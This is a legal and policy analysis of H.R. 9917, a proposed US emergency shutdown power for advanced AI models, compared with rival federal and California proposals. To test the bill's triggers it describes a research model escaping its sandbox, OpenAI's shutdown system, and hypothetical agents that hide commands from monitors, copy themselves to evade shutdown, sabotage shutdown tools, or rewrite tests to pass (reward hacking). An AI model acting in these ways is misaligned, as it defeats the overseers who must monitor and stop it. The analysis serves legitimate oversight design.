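H.R. 9917 applies to an organisation that operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface (a connection that lets other software use the model), a hosted service or something similar. The organisation must also have reached the $500 million revenue threshold in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue from the technology counts towards that threshold, so a company could not stay below it by splitting its sales among subsidiaries.

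The $100 million computing threshold for a covered technology is measured at prevailing US cloud computing prices, whatever the developer paid, but the bill does not say which date's prices apply. Suppose a model needed $110 million of computing in 2026 and cloud prices then fell by a third. The same computing would cost about $73 million, and the developer could argue that the law no longer covered its model, even though the model was just as dangerous. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using prices at the start of training.

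A large laboratory that sells access to its models would normally meet all three conditions. Once the laboratory qualifies through one product, the shutdown duty appears to cover all its models above the computing threshold, including new ones that have not yet earned anything and perhaps ones it has not released. But a new company whose first model went on sale in January and brought in $2 billion by December would have no duties under the bill until the following year.

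The first condition could also cover businesses that don't train models. A software company might build a product on a rented model and earn $600 million from it. The company could stop its own customers from using the model, but only the laboratory that trained it could stop it everywhere. A cloud company that hosts a laboratory's model and sells access to it would have more control, because it runs the machines.

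A university that trained a model with $120 million of donated computing, and let only academics use it, would fall under the exemption for personal, academic or non-commercial use. If it then licensed the model to a drug company for $5 million a year, it would lose the exemption, which applies only if *all* the use is personal, academic or non-commercial. The bill would still not cover the university, because its revenue is far below $500 million. The exemption therefore adds very little at present, but it could matter later. The Secretary must update the definitions of a covered entity and a covered technology every year, and might lower the revenue threshold but could not remove the exemption.

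SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. A private university or non-profit that spent enough on training would have had to build a shutdown capability, just as a company would. This seems more sensible for a duty based on danger, since a model is no safer because its owner makes no money from it. Few small businesses spend $100 million on computing, so few would need the revenue test to protect them from the cost.

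A non-profit evaluator that tests a laboratory's model over the internet would also be outside H.R. 9917, because it sells no access to the model and earns far less than $500 million from it. But the bill could still affect its work, because the Secretary could identify its account as a risk. A tester who tries to make a model write malicious code may well be breaking the laboratory's terms of service. If the evaluator held its own copy of the weights, an order to the laboratory would not stop that copy.

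The hardest case is a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Putting a file online may not count as providing a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and the publisher may earn little from the model directly. If the company also earns $500 million from selling hosted access, the bill applies to it, and it must be able to switch off its own servers, but it would have no way to switch off anyone else's. The Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, so the department could try to cover more publishers. A wider definition would still not give them control over copies they have already released.

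### Copies beyond the developer's control

O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for such models. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* noted that people can also use and modify open models without being monitored. Officials might therefore know that some version of a model was causing harm without knowing who had altered it or where it was running. According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

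Stolen weights create the same problem for a company that never meant to publish its weights. The company could obey an order to shut down every server it owns and still leave a thief's copy running in another country. Complying might even do some harm if defenders were using the same model to find and repair the weaknesses that the thief was attacking.

Cloud providers can sometimes stop a copy of a model that its developer cannot. A bill in the California Legislature would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, but only if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Running a stolen model for a few people takes far less computing, so the duty might never have applied to a thief's use. H.R. 9917 has no separate duty for cloud providers, and neither measure would help with a copy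 on a machine the thief owns.

The useful time to intervene with an open model is before it is published. But H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary issue an order only after a covered incident has happened, so the Secretary cannot block a release because it might later prove dangerous. The bill therefore matters mainly for models that companies keep on their own servers and rent out.

### How fast a company can stop a model

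OpenAI's internal shutdown system gives some idea of what is technically possible. In September 2026, one of the company's research models found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after some confusion over whether they were supposed to.

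In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, which it must present whenever it requests output from a model. The software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. It rejects the job's requests once someone has ended the job, and rejects all requests if Control Room fails. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

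According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the research program may keep running after the cut-off, but it can get no more output from the model. This design is sensible because the company does not have to rely on each of its many research programs to stop itself. It also shows how inference can be stopped without shutting down everything around the model.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate tools for taking down its public models. The 35 seconds also start only when the instruction arrives. Most of the delay in September came before anyone gave a clear instruction, so a faster switch would not have shortened it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. That should help OpenAI notice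 a problem sooner, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

A government order would probably take much longer. H.R. 9917 gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident, so the Secretary might not learn of it until two weeks after the company did, unless officials heard about it some other way. After an order, the company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no limit in minutes or hours for stopping the model. The Secretary could set one in the order, and OpenAI's figure suggests that a company with central control of its systems could meet a fairly strict limit.

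O'Brien and colleagues recommended automatic restrictions for failures that happen too quickly for people to respond, with staff able to step in when monitoring misses something or a decision needs careful thought. This seems right, and it means the company's own systems would have to handle the first minutes of almost any emergency. A government order would be more useful later, if the company had seen the danger and chosen to keep the model running.

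### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model can also hurt people not involved in the incident. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours over its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observed that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products relied on them, and warned that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives or cause serious economic damage.

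If a developer must stop all inference on a model because an agent running on it is attacking a bank, a hospital group that uses the same model to sort incoming emergency calls loses it too. If the hospitals can switch to an earlier version, they may lose some accuracy but can keep working. If the earlier version has the same fault, they need another company's model or enough staff to take the calls themselves, and neither is easy to arrange on the night of the shutdown.

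SB 1047 required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk to critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the general rules, but not when issuing an individual order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not mention the harm the shutdown itself might cause. The company must notify users where practicable, but it can do so after the service has stopped. The bill should require the Secretary to weigh the harm from a shutdown before each order, and to allow hospitals and similar services a short time to switch over unless the delay would be more dangerous than the interruption.

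## What must happen before an order can be given

The Secretary of Homeland Security could weigh a shutdown's effect on hospitals only if the order was lawful, which depends on its trigger. The trigger can be harm, behaviour or danger. A harm trigger applies once a system has killed a certain number of people or caused a certain amount of damage. A behaviour trigger applies when someone finds the system doing something alarming, such as disabling its own monitor, even if it has hurt nobody. A danger trigger applies when officials have good reason to expect a disaster.

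Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to help run its grid, and the agent starts hiding some of its commands from the engineers' monitoring software. Under a harm trigger, officials could act only after a blackout had killed enough people or cost enough money. Under a behaviour trigger, they could act as soon as they learned of the hidden commands. Under a danger trigger, they might have acted a month earlier, if an evaluator had warned that the model was likely to do this. Acting earlier could save more lives, but officials would have weaker evidence, since the evaluator might be wrong.

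H.R. 9917 uses harm and behaviour as triggers. The other proposals of 2026 rely mainly on danger.

### The four covered incidents

H.R. 9917 lists four kinds of covered incident, none of which counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The first is "sabotage of, or interference with," a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology. The clause does not specify who must interfere, so it would cover a model that copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down, an engineer who disabled the shutdown tool, or a hacker who locked the staff out of it. The instruction could come from a manager as well as from the government.

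This breadth is mostly sensible, because blocking a shutdown is dangerous whoever does it. But the clause requires neither harm nor bad intent. A data-centre technician who suspects an instruction is a hoax and spends twenty minutes checking has arguably interfered with it.

The second covered incident is the only one that requires harm. It is conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damages. Injuries do not count towards the 10 deaths. An incident in which a faulty agent at a chemical plant killed nine people and put two hundred in intensive care would qualify only if the economic damages reached $100 million.

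The third is concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The technology itself must do the hiding, so an employee who hid a model's behaviour from the company's monitors would not trigger the clause. An action is fairly easy to identify once someone finds a record of it, but an intention is much harder because officials would have to decide what a model meant to do, perhaps from a few lines of its written reasoning.

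The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a covered technology pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting
- changing operational rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

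All four are alarming. But they follow the word "including", so they illustrate the definition without limiting it.

### What counts as an unintended goal

Suppose a customer tells a released coding agent to fix a bug that makes a program fail an automatic check. The agent cannot find the bug, so it rewrites the check to make the program pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, a well-known fault of coding agents. The agent pursued a passing check when the customer and the developer both wanted a working program. On a literal reading, the agent has pursued an unintended goal, and a loss-of-control scenario has occurred.

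The company would then have 15 days to report the incident, and the Secretary would have the power to issue an order. A company with millions of users might have to file far more reports than the department's staff could read, and a report about an agent hiding commands on a power grid could go unread.

A judge might well read the definition more narrowly. Courts often interpret general words by the examples beside them, and "loss of control" suggests something worse than cheating on a task. An order must also be proportionate to the incident, so a rewritten check could hardly justify a worldwide shutdown. The bill excuses trivial violations corrected within 30 days, which might cover a late report about a trivial incident. But a company would have to decide what to report before any court had ruled, and it could face daily fines for guessing wrong.

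The definition may also miss a serious case, in which a criminal asks a model to help break into a hospital's computers and the model does so. If the criminal counts as the model's "operator", the operator intended the goal and there has been no loss of control. The bill does not define "operator", but its clause on notifying people of an order mentions operators and users separately, so a criminal with an ordinary account may be only a user. In that case neither the developer nor the operator intended the attack, and the definition might apply.

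A criminal who built the model into their own software would have a better claim to be its operator, so the Secretary could have less power to stop a well-organised criminal than a casual one. The harm clause might still apply because the developer did not intend the conduct, but only after the attack had killed 10 people. The company could suspend the criminal's account, but that would not be enough if the criminal had published a jailbreak that thousands of people were using.

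A company's description of its intentions also matters. If the company wrote in its documents that the model's goal is to complete tasks by any effective method, it could argue that rewriting the check was a poor method but not an unintended goal. That argument would be harder to make if the company had described the model's purpose carefully, so the definition gives companies a reason to describe it vaguely.

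Congress could fix much of this by defining a loss-of-control scenario to require both an unintended goal and one of the four acts now listed as examples. That definition would normally exclude the coding agent but still cover the agent hiding commands on the power grid. Misuse by criminals would need a separate clause based on the danger of the act, whatever the model's operator intended.

### A $90 million loss and a $110 million loss

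Two shipping companies each use an agent to manage their bookings. Both agents misread a date format and cancel thousands of valid orders, costing one company $90 million and the other $110 million. Neither case is a loss of control, because both agents were pursuing the intended goal, though badly. Although the agents made the same mistake, the harm clause would allow the Secretary to issue an order only about the one that caused the $110 million loss.

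If the first agent had instead cancelled the orders on purpose, because having fewer orders would make its deliveries look more punctual, it would have been pursuing an unintended goal, and the loss-of-control clause would apply to the $90 million loss. The clause would apply even if staff noticed in time to prevent any loss. The $100 million threshold matters mainly for accidents in which the system was pursuing its intended goal. Companies will usually want to stop such accidents themselves, because they lose money and customers.

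The $100 million figure would also be hard to apply during an emergency. On the third day, the shipping company might know of only $60 million in losses, with the rest emerging over several months as customers cancelled contracts. By the time its accountants had counted $110 million in losses, the developer would probably have fixed the fault. An official could estimate the final loss, but the bill requires the damage to have already happened.

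The bill also leaves open how to add up losses. If the same fault cost sixty customers $2 million each, the total would be $120 million, but a developer could argue that these were separate incidents. "Economic damages" might include lost sales or a fall in a company's share price. A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more specific on both points. It requires the damage to arise from a single incident, and it counts property damage but not a fall in share value.

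### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary can issue an order under H.R. 9917 only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Suppose an evaluator finds that a released model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has used it to do so, and the model has obeyed its instructions and hidden nothing. The Secretary could not order the company to withdraw the model, or even to block questions about viruses, because no covered incident has occurred.

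The Secretary would have no power to make a company throttle its model at the first sign of danger, even if the company were ready to do so. The bill's text mentions a "credible risk" of a covered incident only in the part about the graduated measures that companies might have to build. Public descriptions of the bill can make it sound as if the Secretary could act before a covered incident happens. For example, a news report on Lieu's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), described a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm".

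The drafters may have chosen this limit deliberately. Elsewhere, the bill lets the Secretary refer a company to the Attorney General if a violation "is about to occur", and similar words in the emergency clause would have covered a future incident. The sponsors may have wanted to stop officials from closing a business based only on a prediction, which is a reasonable concern after the June order against Anthropic.

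The clauses on behaviour make the limit less severe. An agent that hides its commands a week before causing a blackout has already caused a covered incident, so the Secretary could act on the hiding and prevent the blackout. The clauses help least when a model is dangerous because of what people can do with it, since it may behave perfectly until someone asks for something harmful.

The bill has a related gap when two companies' models share a fault. It lets the Secretary give an order to "the covered entity at issue". If one company's model sabotaged its shutdown tool because of a training method that a competitor also used, the Secretary could act against the first company but would have to wait for an incident at the competitor.

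The past tense can also give the Secretary too much power, because the trigger doesn't require the danger to be continuing. A company might fix a concealment problem in March and still face an order in June, because a covered incident has occurred. The order would have to suit the "immediacy" of the incident, so a court might reject a harsh one. The trigger would be clearer if it required a continuing danger or a real chance that the incident will happen again.

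### Triggers based on danger

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

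According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relied on Politico's account, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

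The shorter list in Anthropic's draft could leave out some harms that the FRONTIER Act covers. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would meet the FRONTIER Act's test if the danger was great enough, but the shorter list, as reported, does not include chemical weapons. If an agent emptied thousands of pension accounts by tricking their owners, that would count as theft under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the government would probably have to show that the fraud was a cyberattack or that the agent had escaped its developer's control.

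Both lists would probably not cover a simple accident. If a grid agent made a mistake that was likely to cause a blackout and kill 60 people, it would not be attacking anything, building a weapon or evading control. H.R. 9917 would cover this case, but only after 10 people had died.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports critics' objection that Anthropic's draft makes dangerous models harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. The objection is partly supported by the draft's having fewer routes to an order. But both bills require about the same amount of harm, so the larger difference is that Anthropic's draft would make the government go to a judge first. The company promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which would not change the conditions for an order.

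Anthropic had itself suggested a looser test in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a government agency that could act on the results of safety tests. The agency could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework's four categories of risk included AI-accelerated AI development. The three routes in October's draft omit that category. If a laboratory's models were designing their own successors faster than its staff could check them, the laboratory might have met June's test, but it would meet October's only if the danger also involved a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape.

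California's report handles this danger separately. It recommends a power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successor, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This seems better, because runaway development might be dangerous for months without looking like an emergency on any particular day.

According to UA.News, the shutdown power in California's report would cover an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. CalMatters reported the condition that a company has refused to contain its system. This gives the company's own engineers, who will usually know best how to stop their model, the first chance to act. A statute should also cover a company that is trying to contain its system and failing, since officials might need to order a wider shutdown than the company wanted.

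The SAFE AI Act has the least developed trigger, which the announcement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as "serious and immediate danger." The phrase could cover the virus, the power grid and the pension fraud, but without a definition it could also cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to a few dozen people.

| Proposal | What officials must establish | Harm required | Evidence required |
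|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | A covered incident "has occurred" | 10 deaths or $100 million under the harm clause; none under the others | No standard |
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk by a listed route | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Enough to persuade a federal judge |
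| California report | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | Catastrophic for the threat; no figure for loss of control | "Compelling evidence", in UA.News' account |
| SAFE AI Act | A "serious and immediate danger" | No figure announced | No standard announced |

The word "imminent" is ambiguous in the FRONTIER Act, which defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, and the catastrophe could be years away. A model that can teach anyone to make a dangerous virus creates a risk today, even if no terrorist has found the model yet. On this reading, "imminent" adds very little. A company's lawyers would argue that Congress must have meant an approaching disaster, and the bill should settle the point.

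None of these proposals gives a minimum probability either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people means 100 deaths on average, more than many near-certain accidents would cause. The FRONTIER Act requires the risk to be "material", but reasonable officials could disagree about whether one in a thousand is enough.

### Who would notice, and how sure they must be

Deaths and financial losses leave records outside the company, and a shutdown instruction normally leaves one inside it. Concealment is much harder to prove, because the monitor's log shows nothing unusual when a model hides an action successfully, and if the monitor catches the attempt, the company can argue that the model concealed nothing. H.R. 9917 covers concealment but does not mention attempts, so on a strict reading the clause applies only when the concealment worked for a while and somebody discovered it later.

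The discovery would usually have to come from somewhere else, such as another company's network records, a victim or an employee. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July break-in before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, but would first need a reason for suspicion.

A company must report incidents only once it becomes aware of them, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report. RAND noted that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

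A fall in reported escapes would not show that models had stopped attempting them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, pointed out that developers could reduce reports by training a model not to attempt escape, or by accidentally teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Congress could reduce the problem by adding attempted concealment to the trigger and requiring companies to keep a second set of records that the model cannot reach.

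Danger triggers depend even more on evaluators, because there may be no incident to investigate. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) observed that the 72 hours would not run from when the threat first appeared. An evaluator who found a serious danger on the first day of a three-week assessment could apparently wait more than three weeks to report it. The draft also does not require evaluators to be licensed. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

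The proposals also differ on how sure officials must be. H.R. 9917 requires only that the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. The Secretary must report to Congress on that determination after giving an order, but the bill sets no standard of evidence and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence the longer an order lasts. A temporary order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. A longer one needs a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them and include the results. At a hearing, the department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define the phrase. This approach suits emergencies, because officials may know very little on the first night and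 should know much more a month later.

The phrase "compelling evidence" in UA.News' summary of the California report would be a stricter starting point. Legislators would have to choose the exact words, and a small change could decide many cases. If an evaluator had seen a model try to copy its weights once in a hundred runs, officials would have a credible reason to worry that it might escape. They might also have compelling evidence of a serious risk that it would escape, but not that it was about to. The statute should therefore specify whether officials must prove that there is a serious risk of disaster or that a disaster is imminent.

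### Fixed numbers or official judgment

The June order against Anthropic is the best argument for numerical thresholds. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) criticised it as a hurried response, made under powers not designed for frontier AI and without due process for the company. A company can compare a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion with its own safety tests before it releases a model. A threshold would also make it harder for an official who dislikes a company to call a minor fault a catastrophe.

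The figures in the danger-based proposals are similar to those already in California's SB 53. According to CalMatters, that law treats a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or theft or damage above $1 billion. Using similar figures in federal law would let companies prepare one set of risk assessments for both governments.

Harm is much easier to measure after it happens than to predict. An engineer can count the people a blackout killed, but nobody can calculate whether an escaped agent would cause $900 million or $1.1 billion in damage, because the estimate would depend on guesses about where the agent went and how quickly defenders responded. Anthropic's June framework acknowledged that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline. A precise threshold may therefore obscure the fact that officials still have to use their judgment.

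High thresholds can also rule out action after a near miss. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A law that required harm on that scale would not have let officials act on any of those incidents. Under a danger trigger, officials could still use an incident as evidence of what might happen next. For example, an agent that broke into a hospital's network and stopped before touching the ventilators would have caused little damage but shown that it could reach them.

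Judgment lets officials respond to such a case and to dangers that no legislator has thought of, but two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. They would have little established practice to guide them, since RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should lead to an emergency response. Under a standard such as "serious and immediate danger", David Sacks might have said the Fable 5 jailbreak qualified, and Anthropic would have disagreed.

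It is sounder to set numerical thresholds for harm that has already happened and to rely on judgment for future danger. Orders should come with written reasons, and longer orders should require stronger evidence. The law should also separate reporting from shutting down, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Act requires reports of any "loss of control" but reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that if a licensed evaluator finds such a risk, the matter would also go to the Secretary within 72 hours.

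H.R. 9917 uses the same list of covered incidents for reporting and for orders to stop a model. If the list is broad enough for the department to learn of problems early, it also gives the Secretary power to act on minor faults. Narrowing the list to limit that power would leave the department uninformed. With two lists, a company could report attempted concealment that had harmed nobody, but the Secretary would need evidence of serious danger before ordering the company to stop the model.

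## Who gives the order, and how it can be contested

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether the facts meet the bill's trigger for an order, and a company can challenge the order only after it has taken effect. California's report recommends the same sequence. Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before a company had to stop anything.

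In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the national-security law outlet Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warned that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name the official, but it is much vaguer about what happens after that official acts.

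### An official's order or a judge's

An official can sign a shutdown order at midnight on the advice of a few engineers, while a judge has to read an application, understand technical evidence and usually hear from the company. If an agent is breaking into another hospital's network every three hours, waiting until noon for a judge's ruling lets it break into four more. But if the official has blamed the wrong company's model, the midnight order cuts off thousands of customers while the break-ins continue, a mistake that a judge's questions might have exposed.

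The delay could be shorter than twelve hours. Under federal procedural rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally lapses after 14 days. If Anthropic's draft left that procedure available, the Commerce Department might get an order the same night.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft by saying it gives the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak, but the government would have that ability only if the judge agreed. Amodei, the company's chief executive, warned in September that unchecked development could let automated systems seize control of the entire internet within six to 12 months. A company that takes this possibility seriously should want the judge to be required to rule within hours.

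The two designs also use different kinds of court. Anthropic's draft would send the case to the federal district court in Washington, a trial court where a judge can question the engineers and test the government's evidence. H.R. 9917 sends challenges to an appeals court, which normally hears no witnesses and relies on the agency's file. That file could contain little evidence, because the bill requires no hearing before an order. A trial court is better suited to a dispute about what a model did.

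Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal official could step in if the commerce secretary refused to issue an order, whether because of ties to a company's owners or a dislike of regulation. H.R. 9917 has a similar weakness, since only the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order. An official who refuses to use the power could do as much damage as one who uses it too readily, though most of the debate is about overuse.

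A state shutdown power would add a second decision-maker. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. Business Today's list of the state rules that Anthropic's draft would override does not include shutdown orders, so California's power might survive. But the draft would override the state's incident-reporting rules. California's experts want those reports within 48 hours of a critical incident, and the shutdown power would be much harder to use without them.

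A compromise modelled on American surveillance law seems better than either of the existing designs. Under that law, the attorney general can authorise national-security wiretapping immediately in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the judge refuses. An AI law could similarly let an official halt a model immediately, with the order lapsing after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The government could act as fast as under H.R. 9917 but would have to prove its case soon afterwards.

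### The timetable in H.R. 9917

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but neither can veto it. The bill sets no minimum time for consultation, so a phone call to each might satisfy the requirement.

The order binds the company at once. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days.

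| Time since the order | What happens | Maximum fine if the company has defied the order throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect | None yet |
| 48 hours | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | $40 million |
| 7 days | Latest date for the Secretary's answer, if the company used all 48 hours | $140 million |
| 60 days | Last day to petition the appeals court | $1.2 billion |

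The maximum fine is $20 million for each day. The Secretary can impose fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and must consider the company's culpability, past violations and good-faith efforts to comply. The last factor would help a company that tried to obey but could not. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens by imagining such a case, where an AI attacking the power grid has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the company's staff.

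The total could also exceed the figures in the table. A company under an order must stop the model, preserve the weights and notify users, and the Secretary might treat each failure as a separate violation.

For the largest companies, the fines may be too small to deter them from refusing. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from a model would lose $6 billion in revenue if it shut the model down for 60 days, five times the maximum fine for refusing. The fines exceed the lost revenue only for companies that earn less than $7.3 billion a year from the model. For a company just above the bill's $500 million threshold, 60 days of fines would exceed two years' revenue.

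The more serious threat to a large company is a lawsuit. The Secretary can refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a district court for "appropriate relief". This would presumably include an injunction, and a company that disobeyed one would be in contempt of court. Because the company controls the shutdown switch, if it keeps refusing, the government has to persuade a judge before it can force the model to stop.

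The 48-hour limit for requesting reconsideration is too short for a complicated incident. In July, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it. A company in that position would have to file its request before it knew whether its model was responsible. The department that issued the order would also decide the request, so the people who signed the order might be reviewing their own decision.

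A company may be wiser to go straight to court than to ask the Secretary to reconsider first. The bill does not require it to ask, and the D.C. Circuit generally won't hear a challenge while the same party is waiting for an agency to reconsider. A company that petitioned the Secretary could therefore have to wait up to a week before suing, though it would still have at least 53 days to file its case.

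The company could ask the appeals court to suspend the order while the court considers the case. Under the bill, petitioning the Secretary would not automatically pause the order, but the bill leaves in place the court's ordinary power to pause it. The company would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm, and the judges would also weigh the public interest. California's report recommends a similar arrangement in which, according to UA.News, orders would take effect immediately and developers could seek a temporary injunction.

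### Orders with no end date

H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for an order and no duty to lift one. A company that needs 90 days to find and repair a fault will by then have lost both of its chances to contest the order. It could write to the Secretary, who would have no deadline for replying. It might then sue over the delay under general administrative law, but such cases can take months.

The limits in California's report, which are to use the least restrictive measure and to lift the order once it is no longer needed, would also help a court. A judge could ask whether blocking one capability would have been enough, or whether a repair had made the order unnecessary. H.R. 9917's requirement that an order be "proportionate" might support the first question. It might not support the second, because a judge would probably apply it to the facts on the day of the order, before the repair.

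A duty to lift an order still depends on somebody deciding that the danger has passed. Officials may be slow to do this, because they will be blamed if the model causes another disaster and get little credit if it works normally. Under a duty to lift, the company would have to show why the order should end. If the order instead expired after, say, 14 days, the government would have to show why it should continue. Congress could include both a duty to lift and an expiry date.

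The California report would also have the state's Office of Emergency Services investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. H.R. 9917 requires an audit, but only of whether the company obeyed. It also requires a report to Congress on the incident and the order, but sets no deadline and does not require the report to be published. Information that companies give the Secretary under the bill is exempt from freedom-of-information laws if it was not already public. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether an order had been justified.

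### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions in emergencies.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone rotten and demanded that the company hand them over for destruction. The company argued that it was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because rotten food could make people ill before a hearing could be held. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

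*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is a closer parallel to an AI shutdown order, because it concerned a power to halt a business. A federal law let inspectors stop strip mining immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators pointed out that inspectors had sometimes issued such orders wrongly. The Court replied that any regulatory scheme can produce errors, and that the law's validity depended on whether its procedure could correct them. It upheld the law, citing its fairly specific standards, prompt hearings after an order, and operators' access to the courts.

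An order under H.R. 9917 would probably survive a legal challenge in a real emergency, since an AI agent attacking a power grid is at least as urgent a threat as rotten poultry. The bill's five-day deadline also matches the time the mining law gave officials to answer an operator's request for relief. But the mining law required an imminent danger before officials could order a mine to stop work, and the order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine.

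H.R. 9917 does not require a prompt hearing or a continuing danger. A company that received an order in June over a fault it had repaired in March could argue that no emergency excused the lack of a hearing. A court might well agree and cancel that order without striking down the whole law. Adding both requirements would remove most of the constitutional risk. Anthropic's draft largely avoids the problem, because a company would normally be heard before it had to stop.

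Fines this large could also discourage companies from challenging an order in court. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Court held that a state could not make the penalties for breaking a law so severe that nobody dared to challenge it. Unlike the railway in that case, a company under H.R. 9917 can obey the order while challenging it. The bill leaves open whether a company would owe fines for disobeying an order that a court later cancelled, and Congress should settle this.

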